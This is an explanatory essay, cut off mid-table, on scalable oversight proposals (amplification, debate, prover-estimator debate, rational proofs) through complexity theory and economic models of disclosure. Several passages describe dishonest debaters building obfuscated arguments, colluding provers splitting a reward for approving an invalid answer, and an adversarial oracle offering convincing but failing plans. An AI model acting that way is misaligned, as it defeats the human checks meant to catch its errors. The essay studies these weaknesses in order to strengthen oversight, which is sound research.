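In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger rated other training proposals in the same way. He says a proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. An optimal model has the lowest possible loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. On 22 July that year, he raised three of the ratings in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

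| Proposal | What happens in training | First rating | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies the human's answers | P | P |
| Debate | Two models argue before the human | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification | The model copies the answers that the human gives with the model's help | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | The human uses the model's help to score its answers | PSPACE | EXP |
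| Recursive reward modelling | A second model learns to predict such scores, and the first learns to earn high ones | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | One model predicts what the human will conclude, and another looks for arguments that change the prediction | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Each debater can also question copies of its opponent | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | The human can also handle short references to texts of any length | All decidable problems | All decidable problems |

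The ratings are lower bounds, so any of the proposals might reach a higher complexity class. "HCH" stands for "humans consulting HCH", an imaginary arrangement in which a human can consult other humans, who can consult others in turn. In the weak version, they exchange only ordinary text.

### How amplification reaches EXP

Hubinger's corrected proof for imitative amplification shows how a human who does very little work can guide a model through an enormous computation. Take a Turing machine that answers some question within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. It works on a tape divided into cells, and its head reads and writes one cell at a time. The human follows these rules:

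1. If the question is what the machine finally answers, ask the model for its state after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and read the answer from that.
2. If the question is what state the machine is in after i steps and which symbol is under its head, ask the model the same about step i − 1. Also ask for the symbols on either side of the head, and then apply the machine's rule once.
3. If the question is what is in a cell some distance from the head after i steps, find out how the machine moved and what it wrote in its last step. If it didn't write in that cell, ask the model what the cell contained one step earlier.
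4. If the question is about step 0, give the starting state or a blank symbol.

Following any of these rules takes a few moments. The step numbers have at most 31 digits, so the human can write them down.

Training rewards the model for giving the same answers as the human, who can consult the model. An optimal model matches the human on every question. It is right about step 0 because the human can answer questions about that step without help. If it is right about step i − 1, the human's answer about step i is right, and so is the model's. By induction, the model is right about every step up to 2¹⁰⁰.

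In Hubinger's first proof, the human copied the whole tape into each question, so the tape had to be short enough to read, which limited the proof to PSPACE. Asking about one cell at a time removes that limit on memory. The step numbers must still be short enough to write out, so the machine can't run for more than exponential time.

### Correct at the optimum

Hubinger stresses that even if every optimal model gives the correct answer, the human may not be able to verify it. In the proof above, the human never checks the final answer and can trust it only by trusting that the model is optimal.

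Checking whether a model is optimal could be hopeless. Suppose it gives one wrong answer about the machine's state early on, then copies the human on every other question. The human relies on the wrong answer, so everything that follows from it may be wrong too, including the final result. Yet the model disagrees with the human on only one question out of more than 2¹⁰⁰, so random checks would almost never find the error. Sum-check gets around a similar problem by using polynomials, which make one wrong answer show up almost everywhere, but amplification has nothing that does this.

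Small errors would also add up. A model that failed to copy the human correctly once in a billion questions would still make about a thousand errors in a chain of a trillion steps.

Debate has the same limitation. As Irving and colleagues note, a judge who checks answers directly can settle only NP questions, and the step up to PSPACE comes from assuming that both debaters play perfectly. A high rating in Hubinger's table therefore means that a human's feedback could in principle guide a perfect learner to solve harder problems. It doesn't mean that the proposal is safer or that its answers are easier to check.

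### The dispute over optimal play

In the discussion under Hubinger's post, one commenter argued that high ratings might even be bad news:

- No machine that we can build solves problems outside P.
- At the optimum, these proposals would solve problems outside P, so we can't build the optimal models.
- The arguments that the proposals are safe are about optimal models, so they don't establish that the models we would actually train are safe.

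(The argument assumes that P and PSPACE are different, as another commenter pointed out.)

One reply was that P stands in for what the human can do. The first premise then becomes "we can't build machines that solve problems humans can't", which is much less plausible. P is also a loose stand-in. The same commenter noted that he could solve small instances of satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the length of the question, but a person has a fixed amount of time.

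Irving and colleagues had already called their results "analogies only", and they didn't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They wanted to show that, at least in theory, the human's feedback need not limit the system.

Hubinger accepted that arguments about optimal models don't necessarily apply to real ones, and replied that researchers would need guarantees that hold for non-optimal models. The reply about analogies defends the table as a comparison of methods but provides no such guarantees, so it leaves open how a system that plays well, but not perfectly, will behave. In later work on debate, researchers try to address this by limiting the debaters' computing power.

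### Human judgement as an oracle

Replacing the judge with an algorithm, whose code anyone can inspect, also hides the difficulty that nobody has code for human judgement. We can only ask people questions and see how they answer, which makes a person more like an oracle.

Sum-check doesn't work with an oracle like this. The verifier in the earlier example had to calculate g(5, 10), even though the variables could only be 0 or 1. It could do so because it had a formula that it could turn into arithmetic. If part of the formula is "a careful reader would find passage x misleading", the reader can judge passages 0 and 1 but has nothing to judge when a variable is 5, because that value doesn't stand for any passage.

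Debate still works, because Pro and Con choose only meaningful values and the referee consults the human about the position they reach. The theorem that debate covers PSPACE therefore relativises, but IP = PSPACE doesn't. If the oracle gives random answers, then with probability 1 an algorithm with polynomial memory can decide some questions whose answers no single prover can prove.

In June 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, proposed a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Under this rule, most classes require a different arrangement:

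- To reach PSPACE, one prover is no longer enough, but two competing provers are.
- To reach NEXP, two cooperating provers in separate rooms are no longer enough, because the proof that MIP = NEXP also uses polynomials. Two competing provers are enough if each can question the other through cross-examination.

In cross-examination, a debater can question copies of its opponent that haven't seen the earlier answers. The opponent can't adapt its answers to what it said before, so it has to commit to one enormous set of answers in advance, like the oracle with fixed answers that can replace separated provers. The debater then shows the judge a small part of that set where the answers conflict. But the result assumes that two competing debaters play perfectly, a stronger assumption than the original theorem makes about its provers.

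The researchers presented their rule as a heuristic. They hadn't defined exactly which results it excludes, and thought someone might find a useful exception. The rule applies only when the judge is something like a human. If a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof, the program's code is available and the polynomial methods work again.

### Doing without the second prover

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and ask whether one prover could be enough. They want an honest prover that runs in polynomial time and a verifier that consults the oracle far less often than the computation does.

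No method can do this for every computation. Chen and colleagues credit the proof to a 2025 paper by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. For example, a computation might ask a person whether each of 10,000 passages is clear, then report whether the number of clear ones is odd. Changing any one answer reverses the result. If the prover lies about a single passage, a verifier who checks 100 passages at random has a 1% chance of noticing. To be sure of the result, the verifier would have to ask about nearly all of them.

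Chen and colleagues therefore consider computations that are robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose the computation reports whether most of the passages are clear, and 6,000 of the 10,000 are. To reverse this, a prover would have to falsify at least 1,000 answers, or 10% of them. A verifier who asks the person about 50 random passages will miss all the false answers only about 0.5% of the time. (The definition requires a margin like this on every input, so it rules out close votes.)

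The prover must also show that the rest of the calculation is right. It claims to have a list of all the questions to the oracle and their answers. An interactive proof convinces the verifier that the list is at least close to one that gives the claimed result, and the verifier needs to see only a few entries. Robustness ensures that a close list is good enough. The verifier then asks the person the questions in those entries.

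This becomes harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a prover could change its list along the way. Chen and colleagues have the prover send checksums of the list at the start, which weakly commit it to one list. If changing up to a fraction ε of the answers makes no difference, the verifier needs roughly d/ε questions to the oracle for d successive layers of questions. A variant of the protocol needs only about 1/ε questions but, like Micali's computationally sound proofs, is sound only against provers limited to polynomial time.

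The other result is for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, where the verifier needs to ask only one question. This doesn't fit human judgement, but anyone can extend a database into such a polynomial, which has values at points where the database has none, such as 5.

Robustness is a natural requirement for many tasks, since people make mistakes and a conclusion shouldn't depend on any one of their answers. Chen and colleagues suggest creating it by rephrasing questions or asking several people. But their opening example is a long legal contract, which a single harmful clause could make unacceptable. Asking ten people about each clause wouldn't increase the share of answers that depend on the harmful one. In a debate, the rival system would only have to point to that clause.

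### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. It assumes instead that a task breaks down into T steps, each of which a human could judge. In its protocols, the human answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is, and the honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, the honest debater's work is about 20 million operations, ignoring constant factors.

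In the basic method, one system writes out every step and the other points to a wrong one. The human then judges only that step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice and Bob debate the output of a circuit with about a million two-input logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify Bob's gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the number is log₂ s + 3.

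They also applied this method to the judge's own calculation, and proved that the judge needs to read only about log n bits to settle any n-bit question that a polynomial-length debate can settle. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. These results again allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and they count the bits read rather than the time taken. A person may need a long time to understand the step those bits describe.

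In both methods, one debater has to write out the whole argument. For instance, a system that has written a large program would have to document why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Explaining only the parts that the opponent disputes, as Alice does when she counts primes, would take less work.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Dishonest debaters can exploit the fact that only the disputed parts are explained. Beth Barnes described this problem as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

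Suppose Alice claims that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, and Bob, like Lucas, knows that it has factors but not what they are. The smaller factor must be below about 12.1 billion, so Alice splits the numbers up to that point into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false but not which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the half he chooses and makes two more claims. After 34 rounds they reach a single number, and Bob wins only if he has guessed right every time, a chance of about 1 in 17 billion.

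Alice doesn't need to know the factors either. She can produce her argument easily. Both debaters know it has a flaw, but neither can find it. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument the debaters can't fully check, since some of those arguments are correct.

Barnes gave a similar example about the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number. She offered it as a simple illustration and didn't think it would defeat debate. But she reported that dishonest debaters could often create the same situation in ordinary debates between people, in ways that were hard to tell from honest play.

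Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to deal with this by asking less of Bob. He no longer has to find the false claim, but only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is "yes". The more probability he gives to Alice's answer, the more she can expect to earn at this stage.
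2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into a few smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and together.
3. If Bob's new estimates don't fit his earlier estimate for the larger claim, Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting whether the earlier one was too high or too low.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that one.
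5. When the claim is simple enough, the human judges it. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly predicted its direction. A wrong prediction, here or in step 3, costs her the same amount.

Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to 12.1 billion into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Lucas gives her original claim a probability of zero and estimates that each range has a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. Alice has to choose a range without knowing where the factor is, so she will probably choose one that doesn't contain it. Lucas's estimate for that range is then off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range in the same way, his next error is about 1 percentage point, so she earns very little from her obscure argument.

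### What the estimator needs

The guarantee covers only NP ∩ coNP with a human oracle added, which is probably a much smaller class than PSPACE, the class in the original theorem. It also holds only if an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim that comes up.

Finally, her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Two arguments show what this means:

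- A drug works if most studies say so, and two-thirds of them do. To remove the majority, a quarter of those supportive studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter of them are, each has a probability of 1/4 of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ = 4.
- A theorem follows from ten steps, all of which must be right. If a random one of them is wrong, each step has a probability of only 1/10 of being wrong, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ = 10.

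Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which she splits her claims, whatever Bob does. They also proved that for any Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings below

(the probability that her answers are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. This second guarantee doesn't need stability. If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct.

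Stability also affects how long training takes. In a five-round debate with ten smaller claims per round, if Bob picked claims at random, he would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With the new protocol and ρ = 4, the useful signal appears after roughly 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates.

The bound on Bob's computation is less reassuring. The number of calls he needs to make to Alice's abilities grows only modestly with the length of the question, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure it gives for constructing him requires access to the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

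An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above. The theorem is still about averages. It shows that Alice does best in training by answering correctly, but doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate. Someone who receives one answer from the trained system can't check it as they could check a certificate.

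### Can today's systems act as provers?

These results describe what ideal or trained provers could do. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Merlin-Bench, which tests whether existing AI systems can convince a verifier of true claims. Each system receives a problem and the rules of a protocol, then exchanges messages with a verifier program. Under these protocols, a false claim has at most about a 1 in 8 million chance of passing.

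The benchmark has 100 tasks from 15 kinds of problem. Some require a single certificate, and others several rounds of questions and answers, such as proving that two graphs are different by identifying which one a relabelled copy came from. The rest use established tools: Lean for mathematical proofs, Dafny for proofs about programs, and DRAT for proofs that a formula can't be satisfied.

Shu and colleagues tested ten models and ran two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, three times each. The table gives the average number of tasks they completed.

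| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny and DRAT | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

The models that completed more of the certificate and multi-round tasks also tended to complete more of the tasks with established tools.

The scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. Each problem has a hidden structure that allows a fast solution, so the benchmark doesn't test the hardest questions in PSPACE. The researchers also kept a task only if GPT-5.6 Sol could complete it within ten minutes when given that structure and a reference solution, and if at least one weaker model failed it without them. Sol's score therefore measures how often it can find a proof by itself when it is known to be able to carry that proof out.

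Sol identified a correct method but failed to convince the verifier in 8 of the 40 multi-round tasks. The researchers found errors in following the protocol or using the tools in 17.5% of Sol's attempts at the multi-round tasks and 45% of Terra's.

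## What changes if the oracle has motives of its own?

An interactive proof protects the verifier against every possible prover, so it doesn't matter what the prover wants. But the verifier can therefore accept only claims that no prover could fake. Economists who study communication usually assume they know what a source wants, then work out what it would say and how much a listener could infer. A listener who knows the source's interests can sometimes learn from an answer that nobody can check, or even from silence.

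*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes. In models of cheap talk, a source can make any claim without penalty, and nobody can check the claim. In models of verifiable disclosure, a source can withhold evidence but can't lie. Aaronson's genie fits the second model because it can only point to evidence or stay silent.

### Words without evidence

Suppose a source knows the right amount to spend on a search for a lost aircraft. You know only that the amount is between 0 and $100 million, with every figure equally likely. You want to spend the right amount, but the source wants you to spend $10 million more. If you believed its figure, it would add $10 million. If you subtracted $10 million to correct for this, it would add $20 million, and so on.

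A vaguer message can still be believable. Suppose the source says "low" if the right amount is below $30 million and "high" if it is above. You then spend the average of the range, which is $15 million for "low" and $65 million for "high". If the right amount is exactly $30 million, the source would like you to spend $40 million, which is $25 million away from both, so it has no preference between the two words. For any other amount, the truthful word gets the source closer to what it wants, so it has no reason to lie.

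Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions a source with somewhat different interests always communicates like this, in effect reporting only which of several ranges contains the truth. In the search example, at most two ranges can work. There could be seven if the source wanted you to spend only $1 million extra, but if it wanted $25 million extra or more, you could learn nothing from it. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the source can reveal everything it knows if it and the listener want the same thing, but the listener can learn nothing useful from it if their interests are exactly opposed.

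### Why silence gives a seller away

Suppose a seller can prove the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.5 would earn more by proving it. Buyers would then know that silent sellers have quality below 0.5 and would pay them only 0.25. Sellers above 0.25 would then prove their quality too, which would lower the price for silent sellers to 0.125, and so on.

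This process, called unravelling, stops only when every seller except the worst discloses. As long as the silent sellers differ in quality, buyers pay them all a price based on their average quality, and the best of them could get more by disclosing. Buyers therefore treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) credit this result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published it independently in 1981. According to the slides, the result assumes that buyers know the seller always has the evidence, and that disclosure is free.

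### When the source may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped the first assumption to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. If investors know that a manager may have no forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and look the same to them as one who has none.

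Suppose the seller has evidence with probability 1/2, and buyers can't tell whether it does. Let t be the quality above which a seller with evidence discloses. A silent seller may be in either of two positions:

- It has no evidence. This has probability 1/2, and the average quality is 1/2.
- It has evidence of a quality below t. This has probability t/2, and the average quality is t/2.

The average quality of a silent seller is therefore

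(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t).

A seller whose quality is exactly t must get the same price whether they show their evidence or stay silent, so the average quality of silent sellers equals t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Sellers with evidence of lower quality stay silent and get a price of 0.414, although their average quality is only 0.207.

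The same calculation works for other probabilities:

| Chance that the seller has evidence | Discloses if quality is above | Chance of silence | Share of silent sellers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | – |

If there is even a 1% chance that a seller has no evidence, the worst 9% of sellers can hide theirs. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive and a seller with bad results stays silent. In that model, too, the seller always withholds some information.

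Buyers do better if they can find out whether the seller has any evidence. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studies investors who sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the lower the minimum quality the firm is willing to disclose.

### Reading a silent oracle

The same reasoning applies to an oracle that can show a certificate for "yes" but not for "no". Suppose you think at first that the two answers are equally likely, and the oracle then stays silent. How likely is "yes" now?

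- If the oracle wants you to believe "yes" and always finds a certificate when there is one, the answer must be "no".
- If it wants you to believe "yes" but finds only 90% of certificates, the probability of "yes" falls to 9%.
- If it wants you to believe "no", the probability is still 50%, because it would have stayed silent in any case.
- If it finds 90% of certificates and is equally likely to want either answer, the probability of "yes" is 35%.

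In the first case, the oracle's motive makes up for the missing certificate. An astronomer who asks the genie where to look for extraterrestrial life needs to know only that the genie is eager to reveal alien life and never overlooks evidence, not that it is honest.

Learning a source's motives can also hurt the people who rely on it. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) considers a buyer who knows neither an object's value nor how much the seller would profit from selling it. The seller chooses what to disclose about value to steer buyers towards its more profitable objects. If a rule makes those profits public, the seller can no longer steer buyers this way and may stop disclosing information about value, which can leave buyers worse off.

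### Paying instead of checking

In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) return to the fable of Arthur and Merlin. Their Merlin is tired of being poor and refuses to add to Arthur's knowledge for free, so Arthur agrees to pay $1 for each theorem Merlin proves. Arthur then realises that, with the right payments, he may not need the proofs.

For example, if Arthur wants the shortest tour of Sweden and pays more for shorter tours, a Merlin who can find the shortest one will bring it, and Arthur needs no proof that it is the shortest. For other problems, Arthur needs to toss coins to calculate the payment. In a one-message rational proof for a function f, Merlin announces a value y for f(x), and Arthur calculates a payment R(x, y) in polynomial time, with or without coin tosses. The expected payment must be higher for y = f(x) than for any other y.

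Azar and Micali use this to count satisfying assignments:

1. Merlin announces p, the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula.
2. Arthur picks one assignment at random. The outcome is 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Arthur pays Merlin 1 − (outcome − p)² dollars.

Three of the four assignments satisfy x₁ ∨ x₂, so an honest Merlin announces 0.75. He gets about 94 cents if Arthur picks a satisfying assignment and 44 cents if not, for an average of 81.25 cents. If he claimed that all four satisfy it, he would get a dollar three times out of four and nothing otherwise, for an average of 75 cents.

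In general, if the true share is q, Merlin's expected payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

He can influence only the last term, so he does best with p = q. A payment rule that rewards a forecaster most, on average, for announcing the true probabilities is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Glenn Brier published this one in 1950, in a paper on checking weather forecasts. (Azar and Micali's payments are exactly twice as large.)

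Merlin only has to find the count and send it, and Arthur evaluates the formula once. Proving the same count by sum-check would take a round of questions for every variable. The payment also works when the count is zero, so Merlin needs only one message to tell Arthur that a formula has no satisfying assignment. By Toda's theorem, one correct count is enough for Arthur to answer any question in the polynomial hierarchy.

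With a fixed number of rounds, rational proofs cover the counting hierarchy. A problem in this hierarchy is to decide whether more than half of all candidates pass a test, and the test can itself be a problem of this kind, down to a fixed depth. With polynomially many rounds, rational proofs cover PSPACE, the same class as ordinary interactive proofs.

Azar and Micali emphasise that Arthur verifies nothing. A Merlin who falsely claims that all four assignments satisfy x₁ ∨ x₂ usually gets a full dollar, more than an honest Merlin ever gets. Arthur trusts the count only because he believes Merlin maximises his average payment.

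### A lie that costs almost nothing

A formula with ten variables has 1,024 assignments. If the largest payment is a dollar and Merlin's count is wrong by one, his expected payment falls by (1/1,024)² dollars, or about a ten-thousandth of a cent. To make the error cost him one cent, Arthur would have to raise the largest payment to about $10,500, or to about $11 billion for a formula with 20 variables.

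If only one of the 1,024 assignments satisfies the formula, a Merlin who does no work and answers "none" is wrong about whether the formula can be satisfied, but he loses almost nothing.

The rule penalizes large errors, but Arthur could find those himself. He could estimate the true share to within about three percentage points by testing 1,000 random assignments. An error too small for him to notice this way would cost Merlin less than a tenth of a cent.

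Small penalties also cause trouble over several rounds, because Merlin might lie in one round to earn more in the next. Azar and Micali prevent this by keeping the total of all later payments below the smallest penalty for lying in the current round. If every round concerned a ten-variable formula and the first payment were at most a dollar, the second could be at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

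### Larger penalties for wrong answers

The reward gap, or utility gap, is the smallest amount a prover can expect to lose by giving the verifier a wrong answer. Scaling up every payment would also scale up the gap, so theorists compare gaps for a fixed maximum payment. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) notes that a prover may be too lazy to answer correctly for a tiny gain, and that payments to a cloud service must cover the cost of its computation.

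Combining payment with checking can produce a large gap. Suppose Arthur asks whether a formula can be satisfied and offers $1 for a satisfying assignment and 50 cents for the answer "no". Merlin earns 50 cents more by being honest in either case, because a false "no" forgoes the $1 and a false "yes" earns nothing without an assignment to show. Arthur can therefore believe a "no" without proof, just as buyers can infer low quality when a seller stays silent.

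Dye's objection applies here too. A Merlin who can't find the assignment, or hasn't looked, will say "no" and take the 50 cents. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that an assignment exists, looking for it increases his expected payment by only 5 cents, so he won't look if the search costs more than that.

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) applies the same payment rule to two provers who sit in separate rooms and share their payment. If they answer "no", they get 1/2. If they answer "yes", the verifier questions them with an ordinary two-prover protocol and pays 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. They always pass if "yes" is true and pass at most a third of the time if it is false, so a wrong answer lowers their average payment by at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

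Ordinary protocols with separated provers can establish only the "yes" answers to questions in NEXP, unless NEXP = coNEXP. With payments, the verifier can also learn the "no" answers.

### Merlin and Megan

Provers who share their payment may sacrifice some of it on one question to gain more on a later one. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, avoid this by paying each prover separately. In their example, Arthur wants to know whether a network has a valid colouring with three colours. He hires Merlin to answer and Megan to check:

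1. If Merlin says "no", he gets $1. If he says "yes", he must send a colouring.
2. Arthur doesn't look at the colouring, but asks Megan whether it is valid. If she says it is, she gets $1 and Merlin gets $2.
3. If she says it isn't, she must name a link whose two ends have the same colour. Arthur looks up those two colours. If she is right, she gets $2 and Merlin gets nothing. If she is wrong, she gets nothing and Merlin gets $2.

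Megan earns most by approving a valid colouring and exposing an invalid one. Merlin can predict this, so he sends a valid colouring if one exists and otherwise accepts $1. Arthur never has to read more than two colours, however large the network is. Merlin and Megan can both profit from agreeing on the truth, unlike the players in a debate, whose interests are opposed.

The arrangement fails if Merlin and Megan can agree in advance to split the money. If Megan approves an invalid colouring, they get $3 between them, while an honest "no" earns Merlin only $1.

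The table shows what several provers can settle, depending on the gap and on how the verifier pays them.

| Smallest loss from a wrong answer | Provers who share one payment | Provers paid separately |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of the maximum payment | What a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with a fixed number of questions to a NEXP oracle | The same |
| At least 1 divided by a polynomial | The same, but with polynomially many questions, all sent at once | The same, but each question can also depend on earlier answers |
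| At least 1 divided by an exponential | What an exponential-time algorithm can answer with an NP oracle, if it sends all its questions at once | The same |

In Chen and colleagues' model with a shared payment, two provers are always enough.

### What if Arthur cheats?

Arthur has a motive too, since he would rather pay less. Suppose Merlin announces that 75% of assignments satisfy a formula. Arthur owes him about 94 cents if a randomly chosen assignment satisfies it and about 44 cents if it doesn't, so Arthur might pick an assignment that doesn't and claim that he chose it at random.

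If Merlin expects this, he will announce 50% whatever the truth is, because he then gets 75 cents either way. If he announced any other figure, Arthur could pay him less, unless the formula has only one possible outcome. In *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers*, Inasawa and Yasunaga (2017) construct a three-message scheme to deal with verifiers who cheat to reduce the payment. Rolling dice in front of both parties would also prevent this cheating.

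### What you need to know about the source

These methods require different knowledge of the source:

| Method | What you need to know |
|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Nothing about what the source wants |
| Cheap talk | How far the result it wants is from the one you want |
| Verifiable disclosure | What it wants you to believe, and how likely it is to have evidence |
| Rational proof with one prover | That it maximises its average payment and has nothing larger to gain from a wrong answer |
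| Rational proof with several provers | The same, and also whether they share their payments |

A prover can want money without maximising his average payment. A Merlin who dislikes risk would announce slightly less than 75% for x₁ ∨ x₂, because this increases the smaller of his two possible payments. Azar and Micali point out that the prover doesn't have to care about money. Their results apply to any process whose output maximises the expected value of the payment formula.

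A source is harder to deal with if it has an interest in the answer itself. Suppose it would gain $1 million if you believed a false answer. For honesty to be more profitable, lying must lose the source more than $1 million. If you offer full payment for a satisfying assignment and half for "no", the full payment must be more than $2 million. For two provers with a gap of 1/6, it must be more than $6 million. With the scoring rule and a formula of ten variables, preventing an error of one assignment would take a maximum payment of more than $1 trillion.

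## What does a successful check leave unsettled?

Someone who can check a certificate perfectly doesn't need to care what its source wants. But Aaronson's genie only has to convince competent people, who sometimes accept bad arguments.

### Plans that convince and plans that work

In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that people are poor verifiers. If you ask the genie for a plan to stop climate change that people will expect to work, it has to find a plan that convinces people, and a convincing plan can still fail.

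Suppose experts recognise every good plan and mistakenly accept one in a million bad plans. If there are a thousand good plans and a trillion bad ones, they would accept all the good ones and a million bad ones. A genie that picked at random from the accepted plans would give them a bad one 99.9% of the time, even though the experts judge almost every plan correctly.

Other commenters asked for words that would persuade someone. One wanted to know what to say to convince a particular person of a particular claim, and another asked for a tweet that would make Donald Trump resign. You can check such answers by saying the words or posting the tweet. But success shows only that the words persuade, not that they are true, since false claims can also be persuasive.

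Stephens-Davidowitz suggested two partial remedies. If people could score how good a plan seems, they could use binary search to find one with nearly the highest score, although the score would still measure only how good the plan seems. He also proposed asking the genie for an argument that would convince us a particular plan is a terrible idea. This resembles the planner and objector at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, with people as the verifier.

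Asking for objections helps if objections based on real flaws are more convincing than those based on imaginary ones. Debate relies on the same assumption. Suppose there are convincing objections to 99.99% of the million bad plans and to 10% of the thousand good ones. That leaves 100 bad plans and 900 good ones, so a random choice would probably be good. But if there are convincing objections to 99% of the bad plans and half of the good ones, 10,000 bad plans and 500 good ones are left, so about 95% are bad. The questioner also has to trust the genie when it produces no objection. Stephens-Davidowitz suspected that even with these techniques, an adversarial oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than to utopia.

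### Referees who were 99% certain

Long proofs are hard to check even when their authors are honest. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all of the calculations.

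A verifier in an interactive proof can reduce a 1% chance of error to one in 10,000 by repeating the conversation with new coin tosses. Rereading a proof doesn't reduce error in the same way, because someone who overlooked a mistake the first time may well overlook it again, and so may colleagues with similar training.

Hales instead began a project to write out the whole proof in enough detail for software to check. He and his collaborators completed it in August 2014. Readers no longer have to rely on the referees, but they still have to trust the software and check that the formal statement expresses Kepler's conjecture.

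### How many checks should a person make?

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc model a person who questions a language model about a claim. The person rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it after enough successful ones. For each check, the model uses three numbers:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly;
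- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly;
- a is the lowest chance that an honest language model gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

A false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), because in the worst case it passes every check that the person gets wrong. If the numbers are the same for every check, then after n checks

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ,

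chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ.

More checks therefore make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

One of the paper's examples is checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The person can multiply the matrices directly or use a quick random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The aim is to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time, with the same total effort for either method.

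| Method | Accepts a false product, at most | Accepts a true product, at least |
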